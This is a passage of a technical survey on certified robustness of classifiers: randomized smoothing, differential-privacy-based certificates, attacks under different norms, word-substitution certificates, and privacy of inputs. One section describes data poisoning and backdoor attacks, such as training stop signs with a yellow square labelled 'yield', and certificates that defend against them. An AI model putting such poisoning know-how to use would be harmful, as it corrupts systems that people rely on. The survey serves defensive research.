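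Khilji and colleagues extended adaptive Gaussian composition from images to sequential control. In a simulated navigation task, an adversary shifts the centre of the noise around a controller's proposed actions, and each shift may depend on what has happened so far. For three controllers with two settings each, they certified that the controller would, with probability above one half, avoid any safety cost until the goal or the time limit if the total shift stayed within 0.02. The guarantee does not ensure that the controller reaches the goal or cover changes to what it observes. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses f-differential privacy to derive certificates that cover training and testing jointly.

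### Why σ cannot simply follow the input

Some images remain recognizable under heavy noise and could get a large radius, while others need light noise. However, trying several values of σ on each test image and reporting the largest certified radius is unsound. As *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) points out, the certificate requires the same noise distribution for the original and the attacked input. The attacked image goes through the same selection and may end up with a different σ.

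The earlier classifier on the number line, which returns B only between −0.613 and 0.613, gives a simple counterexample. With σ = 1, its smoothed version returns A at 0 with a certified radius of 0.1. If the selection rule uses σ = 0.5 at the input 0.05, the classifier returns B in 78% of runs, so the prediction changes to B at half the certified distance.

In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) worked out the form a valid certificate must take. When the two noise levels differ, the worst base classifier's decision boundary is a sphere rather than a hyperplane, because the length of the noise helps to tell the two inputs apart.

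In high dimensions, the noise level σ can be inferred almost exactly from the length of the noise vector. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a 2-norm of about 27.7 ± 0.35 when σ = 0.5 and about 24.9 ± 0.32 when σ = 0.45, so a base classifier could distinguish the two nearly every time, even on identical images. Súkeník and colleagues calculate the smallest ratio between two noise levels at which any certificate is possible. For p_A = 0.999, it is 0.953 on CIFAR-10 and 0.994 on ImageNet. A fixed σ of 0.5 would certify a radius of 1.5 for such a CIFAR-10 image. If σ varies between inputs, certifying even a radius of 1 requires σ to be at least 0.477 at every input within that distance, and in practice it must stay even closer to 0.5.

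In privacy terms, choosing σ from the clean image is a step without noise. Such a step has no finite μ unless it gives the same σ for all neighbouring images. Guided diffusion can vary its noise because the choice depends only on earlier noisy images, whose privacy loss is already included in the total.

Súkeník and colleagues built a sound method in which σ changes very slowly from one input to the next, which leaves it little room to adapt. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, its accuracy on plain CIFAR-10 pictures at σ = 1.0 was 44.6%, below the 48.0% of ordinary smoothing, and it did no better than guessing on the largest backgrounds. Other methods store a region with a constant σ around each test image they have processed, so each prediction depends on the images that came before it.

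*Dual Randomized Smoothing* avoids both problems because it certifies the choice of σ as well as the label. σ may vary freely beyond the certified distance. With 10,000 runs per certificate, the additional check raised the average time per CIFAR-10 image from 14.07 to 22.58 seconds.

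## Other attack norms, high-dimensional images and text

Most of the certificates so far cover attacks measured in the 2-norm, because Gaussian noise hides a shift of a given length equally well in every direction. Other noise hides shifts of the same length better in some directions than in others, so the attacks a certificate can cover depend on the noise.

### Noise for the 1-norm

Laplace noise is the traditional choice for the 1-norm, but uniform noise often does better. Uniform noise adds an independent random number between −u and u to every pixel value. If an attacker raises one value by r, the range of possible noisy values shifts by r. The old and new ranges overlap except for a share r/(2u) of each, and every noisy value in the overlap is equally likely under both images. For an attack v that changes several values, the share outside the overlap is at most ‖v‖₁/(2u).

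Uniform noise is therefore (0, δ)-differentially private with δ = ‖v‖₁/(2u). At ε = 0, PixelDP's robustness condition is p_A > p_B + 2δ, which gives the radius

‖v‖₁ < u · (p_A − p_B).

The condition is loose for Gaussian noise but exact here, because for some classifiers A loses everything outside the overlap and the runner-up gains the same amount.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, give one rule for all three kinds of noise. If the runner-up has all the remaining probability, the exact 1-norm radius is the number that the noise on a single pixel value stays below with probability p_A. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, this gives:

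| p_A | Laplace | Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| 0.95 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| 0.99 | 2.77 | 2.33 | 1.70 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius for uncertain predictions and Laplace noise for very confident ones. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, uniform noise came out well ahead. They chose the best noise level at each radius and obtained these certified accuracies:

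| 1-norm radius | ImageNet, Laplace | ImageNet, uniform | CIFAR-10, Laplace | CIFAR-10, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 55% | 61% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 49% | 39% | 59% |
| 2.0 | 26% | 42% | 16% | 43% |
| 4.0 | 14% | 25% | 3% | 18% |

They explain the advantage with geometry. Uniform noise fills a region around the image, and the best region of a given volume is the one that overlaps most with itself after the worst permitted shift. For 1-norm attacks this region is a cube, the shape that independent uniform noise fills, and for 2-norm attacks it is a ball. These shapes, called Wulff crystals, have been known in the physics of crystal growth since 1901. The theorem covers predictions whose probability is barely above one half, which fits the top rows of the first table. For the 2-norm, several other kinds of spherically symmetric noise performed about as well as Gaussian noise,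 but none beat it.

### Attacks that change a few features

An attacker with a 0-norm budget may change a few pixels by any amount, so adding moderate noise offers little protection. Randomly deleting pixels works better. In the simplest version, each run keeps each pixel independently with probability q and blanks out the rest. If an attacker changes k pixels, a run blanks out all of them with probability (1 − q)^k and then behaves exactly as it would on the original image. This again gives ε = 0, now with δ = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

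In the running example, with p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2, the certificate holds as long as δ is below 0.3. If each run keeps 5% of the pixels, the certificate covers any change to 6 pixels. If each run keeps 2%, it covers any change to 17 pixels, provided the network still recognizes the picture from so few.

Replacing pixels with random values instead of blanking them satisfies the same bound. Privacy researchers call this randomized response. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) derived guarantees for such discrete noise in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*.

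### The f-divergence framework

The proofs so far each use their own measure of how far an attack moves the distribution of noisy inputs. Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, turned them into one recipe. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence between two distributions P and Q is

D_f(P‖Q) = E[f(P(z)/Q(z))], with z drawn from Q.

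Choosing f(t) = t · ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Choosing f(t) = max(t − e^ε, 0) gives the smallest δ for which P and Q satisfy the one-sided (ε, δ) inequality. Choosing f(t) = t^λ − 1 gives a number that determines the Rényi divergence of order λ. The framework therefore includes both PixelDP's approach and that of Li and colleagues.

The recipe has three steps:

1. Calculate the largest divergence that a permitted attack can cause between the noisy versions of the original and the attacked input.
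2. Consider every distribution within that divergence of the original, including those that no attack can produce.
3. Score each run +1 for class A, −1 for a chosen rival and 0 for any other class, and find the lowest possible average score over all these distributions. If it is positive for every rival, the prediction is certified.

The last step is a convex optimization problem over only three numbers, however large the image is. This is because only three scores are possible and, since f is convex, the worst distribution multiplies the probability of each score by a constant factor.

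For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the smallest change that removes A's lead moves both to 0.5, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.223. With Gaussian noise, shifting the input by v produces a divergence of ‖v‖²/(2σ²), so the certified radius is 0.668σ, compared with the exact 0.842σ. The certified radius is smaller because step 2 also covers distributions that a shifted Gaussian can never match.

Yang and colleagues report that the framework becomes as tight as the exact method in a certain limit, but that its radii are too loose in practice for non-Gaussian noise. The framework's strength is its generality. For example, *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) uses it for simultaneous noise on a network's weights and input.

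The f in "f-divergence" means something different from the f in "f-differential privacy". An f-divergence applies f to probability ratios and averages the results to get a single number, whereas in f-differential privacy, f is the guarantee, a curve that limits the error rates of every possible test. One divergence usually contains less information than the curve, but the whole family with f(t) = max(t − e^ε, 0), one for each ε, is enough to recover the curve.

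A looser divergence bound can still be useful when the exact comparison does not hold. Khilji and colleagues give an example in which a filter discards some noisy inputs. With σ = 1, the filter keeps only points in two narrow horizontal bands, each with its own label. At a point 0.1 from the decision boundary, counting the discarded runs gives a valid radius of 0.041. Gaussian comparisons fail for the points that remain, but a bound on their Kullback–Leibler divergence still holds and certifies a radius of 0.095.

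### From the 2-norm to the ∞-norm

Much research on adversarial examples measures attacks in the ∞-norm, where an attacker can change every pixel value slightly. The usual way to certify against these attacks is to divide a 2-norm radius by √d, where d is the number of values in the image. Standard benchmark attacks change each value by up to 8 or 16 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Image | Numbers | ∞-norm radius from a 2-norm radius of 0.5 | 2-norm radius needed for 8/255 |
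|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey | 784 | 4.6/255 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 2.3/255 | 1.74 |
| Photograph, 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 0.33/255 | 12.2 |

Even if all 100,000 runs agreed, certifying the photograph would require noise with σ = 3.2, more than three times the range from black to full brightness.

PixelDP's own ∞-norm results were weak, as Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge. On MNIST, Wong and Kolter's defence had already certified 91.6% of images at an ∞-norm radius of 0.1. To match this by converting a 2-norm guarantee, PixelDP would need a 2-norm radius of 2.8, but with L = 0.3 it certified 91.6% of images at 0.19 and 65% at 0.39. Its loose proof explains only part of the gap, since the exact formula would increase the 0.39 radius to roughly 1.4.

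The gap was smaller under actual attacks. On CIFAR-10, PixelDP had 69% accuracy under ∞-norm attacks of size 0.01, 8 points below the adversarially trained model from Madry's group. At size 0.06, PixelDP's accuracy was zero and the other model's was 22%. On SVHN, PixelDP was more accurate than Wong and Kolter's much smaller network under attacks up to size 0.015, but less accurate under larger ones.

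Smoothing later became competitive on small images. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) combined Gaussian smoothing with a strong form of adversarial training and converted the certified ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius. It certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, compared with 54.0% for the best method without smoothing that it lists. The comparison excludes models trained with extra data.

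### Can other noise avoid the factor √d?

Three groups showed in early 2020 that changing the noise helps little. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) has the simplest proof. It uses a base classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. If the noise is independent across pixels, it mostly cancels, and the total has a standard deviation of only √d · σ. An attacker who raises every value by r raises the total by d · r, so an r of about σ/√d is enough to change the prediction.

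The theorem covers independent noise with the same symmetric, continuous distribution at every pixel. If p_A is at least ½, no ∞-norm certificate based only on p_A and p_B can exceed

σ/(2√2 · √d) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

For probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, this is 1.58σ/√d, while converting the Gaussian radius gives 0.84σ/√d. Better noise of this kind could at most roughly double the radius at these probabilities. Uniform noise is far worse, because its ∞-norm radius stays below 3.47σ/d however confident the prediction is. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, that limit is 0.14/255, compared with a radius of 1.9/255 for Gaussian noise in the running example.

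Blum and colleagues also allow noise that is correlated between pixels. They assume that the noise guarantees robustness for every possible base classifier whenever the leading class is ahead by more than a chosen margin. The noise distribution must then stay nearly the same after any permitted shift, since otherwise some classifier could detect the change and lose robustness. The permitted shifts include at least d/2 mutually perpendicular ones that each change about half or more of the pixel values by the full r, so each has a 2-norm of at least √(d/2) · r. The noise has to be wide in all these directions, so its standard deviation must grow in proportion to √d · r for at least 99% of the pixel values. Dividing a Gaussian radius by √d is therefore nearly optimal.

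Blum and colleagues establish the growth rate, but their bound has a weak constant, and they did not try to optimize the constants. For a radius of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 photograph and a margin of 0.6, their inequality requires a typical noise of only 0.45 per value, while Gaussian smoothing needs 14.5.

Yang and colleagues go further and allow the noise to depend on the input in any way. Their theorem assumes that the certificate uses only the class probability, and that some test can still distinguish any two images at distance 1 or more after noise is added. The largest useful ∞-norm radius then shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. For the 1-norm and the 2-norm, it stays below a constant whatever the image size.

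They call the second assumption very mild, but it seems stronger than that for the ∞-norm. Two photographs that differ in a single pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at distance 1, yet an animal classifier doesn't need to tell them apart. Very strong noise could hide that pixel and still leave cats distinguishable from dogs, because images of cats and dogs differ in thousands of pixels.

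Large images can tolerate more noise than small ones. If we double an image's width and height, four pixels show what one pixel showed before, and averaging those four pixels halves the noise. We can then double σ without losing accuracy, which exactly offsets the doubling of √d. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from a width of 32 to 48 and 64, raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and got similar accuracy curves. This supports their theorem, as they say, but it also shows that noise growing with √d need not obscure the image, at least when the extra pixels add no new detail.

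Several approaches could still avoid the limits set by these theorems. A certificate can use more than the class probabilities. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, by Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, does this without changing the noise. Dvijotham and colleagues also offer a version that uses much more information about the base classifier, but Yang and colleagues say it takes 100 times as much computation as the simple methods. Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension first, for example with an autoencoder, and the adaptive masks described earlier do something similar for irrelevant pixels. Yang and colleagues also leave open whether methods designed for many classes could do better, since current ones compare only the top two.

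### Word substitutions

Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, since a word is either replaced or not. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) presents WordDP, a method that treats a sentence as the database and its words as the records. The attacker may replace up to L words with synonyms from a fixed table, and two sentences are neighbours if both are in the set of sentences that such an attack can produce.

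WordDP randomizes the text with the exponential mechanism, a standard privacy tool that picks an option from a list with probability proportional to exp(ε · utility/(2Δ)), where Δ is the sensitivity of the utility. Here the options are the sentences with up to L substitutions, and a sentence has higher utility when its class scores are closer to those of the input. A classifier then labels the chosen sentence. The scores, averaged over many draws, must satisfy PixelDP's robustness condition with δ = 0, so A's score must exceed e^(2ε) times any other class's score.

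Calculating the exact probabilities would require classifying every possible sentence. Wang and colleagues instead draw sentences uniformly and weight their scores, which takes one run per draw plus one for the input. They tested a small recurrent network on IMDB film reviews and AG News articles. A synonym attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 17.2% and 19.4%, respectively. WordDP correctly classified up to 97.2% and 71.9% of the attacked versions of texts it had certified.

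They compare WordDP with *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), a certificate that also uses random synonyms but not differential privacy. In the same tests, *SAFER* reached 72.7% and 64.7%. It took 230 seconds per film review, compared with 6 for WordDP.

The 71.9% figure is difficult to reconcile with a valid certificate. Wang and colleagues put accuracy on unattacked texts at close to 100%, so about a quarter of the certified news articles must have changed label under attacks of a permitted size. One possible reason is that the certificate covers only substitutions in the defender's synonym table, which can differ from WordNet, the dictionary the attack used.

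The proof also seems to have a gap. If a sentence has two replaceable words, each with one synonym, and L = 1, the mechanism can never choose the version with both words replaced when it starts from the original. It can choose that version after an attacker has replaced one of the words. The probability of that choice thus rises from zero to a positive value, which violates differential privacy with δ = 0. *SAFER*'s slow step handles this kind of mismatch by computing how much the synonym sets of the clean and attacked text overlap.

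The argument does work if L is large enough to cover every replaceable word and synonyms always come in closed groups, because the original and attacked sentences then have the same list of options. But one could then set ε = 0 and choose uniformly from the list, and the average scores would be identical before and after any attack. The protection would come from ignoring which synonym the author used, and a positive ε would only make the choice depend partly on the original wording.

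### Attacks that no norm describes

Even a valid word-level certificate covers only one kind of edit. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) also consider attacks that insert words. Inserting one word moves every later word by one position, so a position-by-position comparison may count nearly the whole text as changed.

Norm bounds also exclude some attacks on images. Lecuyer and colleagues restrict PixelDP to norm-bounded attacks and note that others exist, such as distortions that move pixels instead of recolouring them, as a slight rotation does. Adding noise to the rotation angle instead of the pixels gives a certificate that covers only rotations.

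In *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) class the stickers on a stop sign as inconspicuous changes, which people see but do not find suspicious. The 0-norm can count the pixels under a sticker, but the number is too large for a useful certificate. A sticker covering 5% of a 224 × 224 photograph changes about 2,500 pixels. If we used random deletion to certify the running example against this sticker, each run could keep only about 7 of the photograph's 50,176 pixels. A certificate for stickers has to use the fact that the changed pixels are next to each other, which the 0-norm does not measure.

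Paraphrases are even harder, because two sentences can express much the same opinion without sharing a word, for example "This film is a waste of two hours" and "I want my evening back."

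## Why robustness to changed inputs is not robustness to contaminated training data

The certificates so far concern a finished model and a changed test input. An attacker who inserts or alters training examples changes the model itself, and no certified radius limits the effect of that. The two problems are easy to confuse, because the more common use of differential privacy in machine learning is to protect training records. Both uses rely on the same inequality and often on the same Gaussian noise:

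| | Input-level differential privacy | Differential privacy for training data |
|---|---|---|
| The database | One test input | The training set |
| A record | A pixel or other feature | A training example |
| Neighbours | Two versions of the input within distance L | Two training sets that differ in one example |
| When the noise is drawn | At prediction time, afresh in every run | During training |
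| What stays stable | The average scores of a fixed model | The distribution of trained models |
| The attacker it limits | Someone who alters a test input | Someone who alters training examples or tries to infer them |

Lecuyer and colleagues state that their learning algorithm is not private, and that private learning algorithms do not necessarily produce PixelDP models. PixelDP adds noise during training only to accustom the network to it, and nothing limits how much one training example can change the weights. DP-SGD, the standard method for imposing such a limit, clips each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length at every training step and adds Gaussian noise to the sum before updating the weights.

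A certificate can apply to a wrong label that an attacker planted. Suppose the attacker adds many pictures of stop signs with a yellow square to the training data, all labelled "yield". If the trained classifier then labels 99% of the noisy copies of such a sign "yield", and the noise has σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier's certified radius is 0.58. The certificate is correct, but the label is wrong, and no change to the picture smaller than 0.58 can restore the right one.

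### Neither guarantee implies the other

A learner could return a classifier that predicts the most common training label for every input. Changing a test image then cannot alter the prediction, so every certified radius is infinite. But if the training set has 51 cats and 50 dogs, relabelling one cat as a dog changes every prediction from "cat" to "dog". The learner returns the "cat" classifier with probability 1 on the original data and probability 0 on the altered data, so it satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with respect to its training data only with δ = 1, which guarantees nothing.

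The opposite case is a learner that ignores its data and always returns the same classifier. This classifier gives class A the score 1/(1 + exp(−1000 · (z − 0.5))), where z is the value of the first pixel. Changing the training set has no effect, so the learner is perfectly private, with ε = 0 and δ = 0. But lowering z from 0.501 to 0.499 lowers the score for A from 0.73 to 0.27, so an attacker can change the prediction with a tiny change to one pixel.

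Making the first learner private would not by itself protect its predictions. Suppose it adds Laplace noise to the lead of cats over dogs and returns "cat" if the noisy lead is positive. Relabelling one example changes the lead by 2, so ε = 1 requires a scale of 2. With 51 cats and 50 dogs, the learner returns "cat" with probability 0.70, which falls to 0.30 after one cat is relabelled as a dog. These probabilities satisfy the privacy guarantee, but the more likely label has changed. With 61 cats and 40 dogs, the probability of "cat" stays above 0.999 after the same relabelling. Robustness to changed training data therefore requires the same two conditions as robustness to changed test inputs, a stable output distribution and a clear lead for one class.

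### One model with both guarantees

A model can have both guarantees at once. If we train a classifier with DP-SGD and then smooth it at prediction time, the smoothing doesn't use the training data again, so the training guarantee still holds by post-processing. The smoothing proof also holds, because it applies to any base classifier. Jin and colleagues describe one such combination, DP-CERT, which uses noisy copies of the images in DP-SGD training. It is difficult to keep the model accurate under both kinds of noise.

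Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, try to make one set of noise levels serve both purposes. They also want to train on adversarial examples, which carries a privacy risk of its own: they cite work by Song, Shokri and Mittal on how such training can disclose which examples a model learned from. Their method, StoBatch, trains a network in four steps:

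1. It adds Laplace noise to the training images.
2. It adds more Laplace noise, with twice the scale, to the features in the first hidden layer.
3. It replaces the training objective with a polynomial approximation and adds noise to the terms that contain the true labels.
4. It makes adversarial examples from the noisy images, never from the originals, and trains on both.

At prediction time, StoBatch runs the network many times with new noise on the image and the features, using the same amount of noise as in training. The training noise has already affected the weights, but it cannot hide a change to a test image.

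The usual Laplace formula turns each noise level into a robustness guarantee, whatever the reason for choosing that level. Phan and colleagues calculate one attack size L₁ for the image noise and another, L₂, for the feature noise, both at the same ε. They then use composition to get a guarantee for both together, up to size

L₁ · L₂ / (L₁ + L₂).

For L₁ = 0.2 and L₂ = 0.3, this is 0.12. Phan and colleagues present the combination as an advantage over adding noise in only one place, but the result is smaller than either size alone.

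The formula is less pessimistic than it looks, because it applies to the product of the scores from two runs, one with new image noise and one with new feature noise. Suppose each run gives the two classes average scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and the runs separately certify attacks up to sizes 0.2 and 0.3. The products average 0.64 and 0.04, so the ratio between the classes rises from 4 to 16. This doubles the ε that the robustness condition tolerates and raises the combined size from 0.12 to 0.24. With two classes and independent runs, the combined size is a weighted average of the two separate sizes, so it never exceeds the larger one. Adding both kinds of noise in a single run would be simpler. The features come from the noisy image, so the image noise alone guarantees L₁ by post-processing, and the feature noise alone guarantees L₂. The larger of the two then applies.

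The training-privacy half of the claim has more serious problems. In the published algorithm, StoBatch draws one noise vector and adds it to every training image. This can protect a sum over the images, because the small shares of noise add up to the full amount, but it doesn't protect individual images. Subtracting one noisy image from another removes the noise and leaves the exact difference between the originals. The later layers process the images one at a time, so the analysis requires each image to be private.

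The StoBatch analysis also seems to confuse the two kinds of neighbours. It sets the ε for the noisy images to 1 divided by the noise scale, which is correct for a change of size 1 in the 1-norm. That is a natural unit for an attack on a test image, but replacing a training example can change every pixel. StoBatch uses pixel values from −1 to 1, so two 784-pixel MNIST digits can differ by up to 1,568 in the 1-norm. Even with separate noise for every image, the ε for this step could be up to 1,568 times the stated value.

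On CIFAR-10, StoBatch had a reported average certified accuracy of 42.6% against ∞-norm attacks of sizes from 0.05 to 0.5, with little variation. SecureSGD, an earlier combination of PixelDP and DP-SGD by the same group, reached 19.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 28.3% for StoBatch and 8.7% for SecureSGD.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the noise the formula requires. An ∞-norm attack of size 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image can have a 1-norm of 1,536. Even if the correct class averaged 0.99 in both runs, the combined formula would need a Laplace scale above 300 on pixels whose range is 2. No network could recognize a picture under fresh noise that large. If the noise vector were the same for every training image, a network could learn to cancel it, which might explain some of the accuracy. But a certificate needs fresh noise. The results need an independent check before anyone relies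 on them.

### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes both the training data and the test input. Training pictures with a yellow square teach the model to associate the square with "yield", and the attacker later sticks a yellow square on a real stop sign. Either change alone may have no effect, because the contaminated model can still classify ordinary signs correctly and a clean model can still recognize a stop sign with the square on it. Separate certificates for training data and test inputs can therefore both hold while the combined attack succeeds.

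*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* treats training and prediction as a single mechanism that takes a training set and a test input. Two such pairs are neighbours if the training sets differ in at most k examples and the test inputs are at most r apart. A certificate guarantees that every neighbouring pair gives the same prediction. If at most k training examples are contaminated, the clean data would therefore have given the same label, and the defender doesn't need to know which examples are contaminated.

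The probabilities p_A and p_B now cover random training as well as random noise on the test input. The condition from f-differential privacy still applies, but the curve f has to describe training and prediction together. For Gaussian steps, we can add the squares of the μ values. The paper combines different kinds of steps, such as training on random batches followed by Gaussian noise on the input, and the curve for such a combination usually has no simple formula.

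It therefore works with the privacy profile δ(ε), the smallest valid δ for each ε. The profile contains the same information as the curve, and existing software can compute it for long sequences of mixed steps. The privacy losses (logarithms of probability ratios) of independent steps add up, so the software can combine their distributions numerically. The prediction is certified if

max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p_A − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − p_B − δ(ε)) > 1.

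The first term is PixelDP's lower bound on the probability of A, and the second is the same bound for "not B". PixelDP uses one pair of ε and δ for both, but here each term can use its own best pair. The ε may also be negative, which turns the bound on A into the bound on "not A" that made the earlier certificates exact, so the formula automatically gives the better of the two.

#### Voting among separately trained models

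One version of the certificate uses deep partition aggregation, a defence by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi. It splits the training set into N parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. If k changes to the data affect at most k parts, a model chosen at random is unaffected with probability at least 1 − k/N. With Gaussian noise on the test input, the profile becomes

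δ_joint(ε) = k/N + (1 − k/N) · δ(ε),

where δ(ε) describes the input noise alone. In other words, the proof gives up on the affected models and applies the ordinary smoothing guarantee to the rest.

For the running example, with p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2 over all models and noise, 100 parts give these radii:

| Changed training examples | Certified radius for the test input |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84σ |
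| 10 | 0.62σ |
| 20 | 0.36σ |
| 30 | None |

The price is that each model learns from only 1% of the data.

#### Private training with input noise

The other version trains with DP-SGD. Each training example has a small probability of being included in a given step, so most steps don't use it. According to the paper, at high noise levels such a step behaves almost like one that uses all the data and adds Gaussian noise, with the noise divided by that probability.

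This allows a rough calculation for the paper's CIFAR-10 settings, which use a clipping length of 1, a noise level of 3 and batches of about 128 from 50,000 images. Eight passes over the data take about 3,125 steps, and each added or removed example contributes about 0.048 to μ, so ten contribute 0.48. The running example stays certified up to a total μ of 0.842. This leaves √(0.842² − 0.48²) = 0.69 for the test input, so its radius falls from 0.84σ to about 0.69σ. The actual certificates use the numerical accounting instead of this approximation.

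The paper gets tighter bounds by treating additions and removals separately. An attacker who makes 100 changes could add 100 examples, remove 100, or use any mix of the two, which gives 101 cases. Checking each case separately certifies more than using a single curve that covers the worst features of all of them.

Sampling takes a lot of compute here, because estimating p_A requires many trained models, not just many noisy copies of the input. If the defender trains 100 models and all of them agree, μ is at most 1.50, the same limit as for 100 runs of CERTIFY. By the rough calculation above, that covers about 31 added or removed training examples out of 50,000 but leaves nothing to cover changes to the test input. The defender can train the models in advance and reuse them for every test image.

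The paper tested both versions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. For attacks on the training data alone, its analysis of DP-SGD certified higher accuracy than an earlier analysis by Shijie Liu and colleagues based on Rényi divergence. The paper also found an error in the earlier proof. If one example can change the sum of the gradients by 1, then k examples can change it by k, but the proof kept the limit at 1 for all k. For backdoors, the paper plots certified accuracy to compare partition voting with DP-SGD for different numbers of changed examples and sizes of test perturbation.

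In another experiment, the attacker can only alter training images slightly, not add or remove them. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images then helps, because the distributions of the noisy original and noisy altered images overlap. The paper multiplies the profile by the share of the distributions that does not overlap, which is 38% if the alteration is as large as the noise's standard deviation. This factor is correct if the limit on the alteration applies to all altered images together. If each of k images can change by that amount, the combined change can be √k times larger, which makes the overlap smaller.

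### Does input-level privacy keep the input secret?

PixelDP limits what one noisy run can reveal about small details of the input, but its final answer averages many runs. Lecuyer and colleagues state that this average does not satisfy differential privacy. If the exact average is 0.800 for one image and 0.799 for another, anyone who sees the average can tell which of the two images produced it.

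Estimating the average score from a limited number of runs gives an image only weak privacy protection. With σ = 0.25 on the pixels, a single run has μ = 0.4 for two images at distance 0.1. Over 300 runs, composition gives μ = √300 · 0.4 = 6.9, far above the 3 that Dong, Roth and Su consider basically not private. This weak protection would matter to a user who wants to keep an image secret from someone who sees the average scores.

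Many services return only a label, which reveals much less than a fuller output would. Jin and colleagues base a definition of privacy on this. An input x satisfies (R, τ)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − τ, every input closer than R to x gets the same label as x. Suppose an observer picks any input x′ within that range, and a fair coin decides whether the service labels x or x′. If the two inputs have the same label, the observer learns nothing about the coin from seeing it. The observer therefore guesses correctly with probability at most ½ + τ/2, or 50.5% for τ = 0.01.

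This guarantee is weaker than differential privacy. It protects only inputs that have a certificate, and an input near a decision boundary may have a certified radius close to zero. It also covers only the predicted label. If the service also reports the certified radius, as PixelDP can, the radius may differ between two neighbouring inputs and reveal which one was submitted.

The proof also has a gap when the service estimates the label by voting, because it assumes that x and x′ get the same label. This is true of the exact smoothed classifier, but if x′ lies near the edge of the certified region, class A may win only 51% of the noisy runs on x′. A vote of 100 runs then returns another label about 42% of the time, whereas at x, with p_A = 0.99, it almost always returns A. The observer can therefore guess which input was used about 71% of the time. The smaller radius that Cohen, Rosenfeld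 and Kolter suggest, within which A keeps a chosen margin, would largely fix this.

#### Inferring a patient's age

Jin and colleagues also consider an observer who knows everything about a person except one sensitive attribute. If the input has a certified radius R, all values of the attribute within R of the true one give the same label, so the observer cannot narrow the attribute down to an interval shorter than 2R.

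They tested this on 100,000 medical insurance records, with a model that predicts whether a patient is high-risk. The attack fixes all other attributes and searches for the range of ages up to 60 that would produce the same positive label:

| | Median range of possible ages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 23.5 years | 100% |
| σ = 0.6 | 27.7 years | 92.9% |
| σ = 1.0 | 30.0 years | 84.2% |

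The strongest setting adds about six and a half years of uncertainty and lowers accuracy by almost 16 points. Limiting the search to ages up to 60 understates the protection, because it ignores older ages that fit the label. At σ = 0.1, however, the median range was 23.4 years, slightly narrower than without protection. The certificate guarantees a minimum range, but the unprotected model's range may already have been wider than that minimum.

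#### Reconstructing faces

The second experiment tested model inversion against a network that recognizes 1,000 people. In this attack, an attacker repeatedly adjusts an artificial image until it resembles a typical member of some class. The attacker decides which direction to move in by making small changes to the image and seeing how the label changes, and smoothing hides many of these label changes. Smoothing with σ = 0.05 and 100 runs per query cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 21%, while the network's accuracy stayed at 98.4%. With DP-SGD, the success rate was 44% at 97.3% accuracy, and it fell to 17% only when accuracy dropped to 61.7%.

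This comparison is less informative than it looks. The DP-SGD models had ε values between 3 million and 115 million, which give no meaningful privacy guarantee. Also, differential privacy for training data hides the effect of a single record, but a person's typical appearance can come from many photographs.

The smoothed network always returned the majority label without checking for a certificate, so the 21% measures resistance to one attack and does not test the guarantee. Jin and colleagues used the attack's recommended settings, and an attacker who tried larger changes, beyond the region where the label stays constant, might do better.

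Robust Privacy also doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model. In model distillation, the attacker collects labels for many inputs and trains a new network on them. When Jin and colleagues increased the noise, the copy became less accurate, but so did the original. Robust Privacy hides small differences around each input but leaves intact the overall pattern of labels, which the copy learns.
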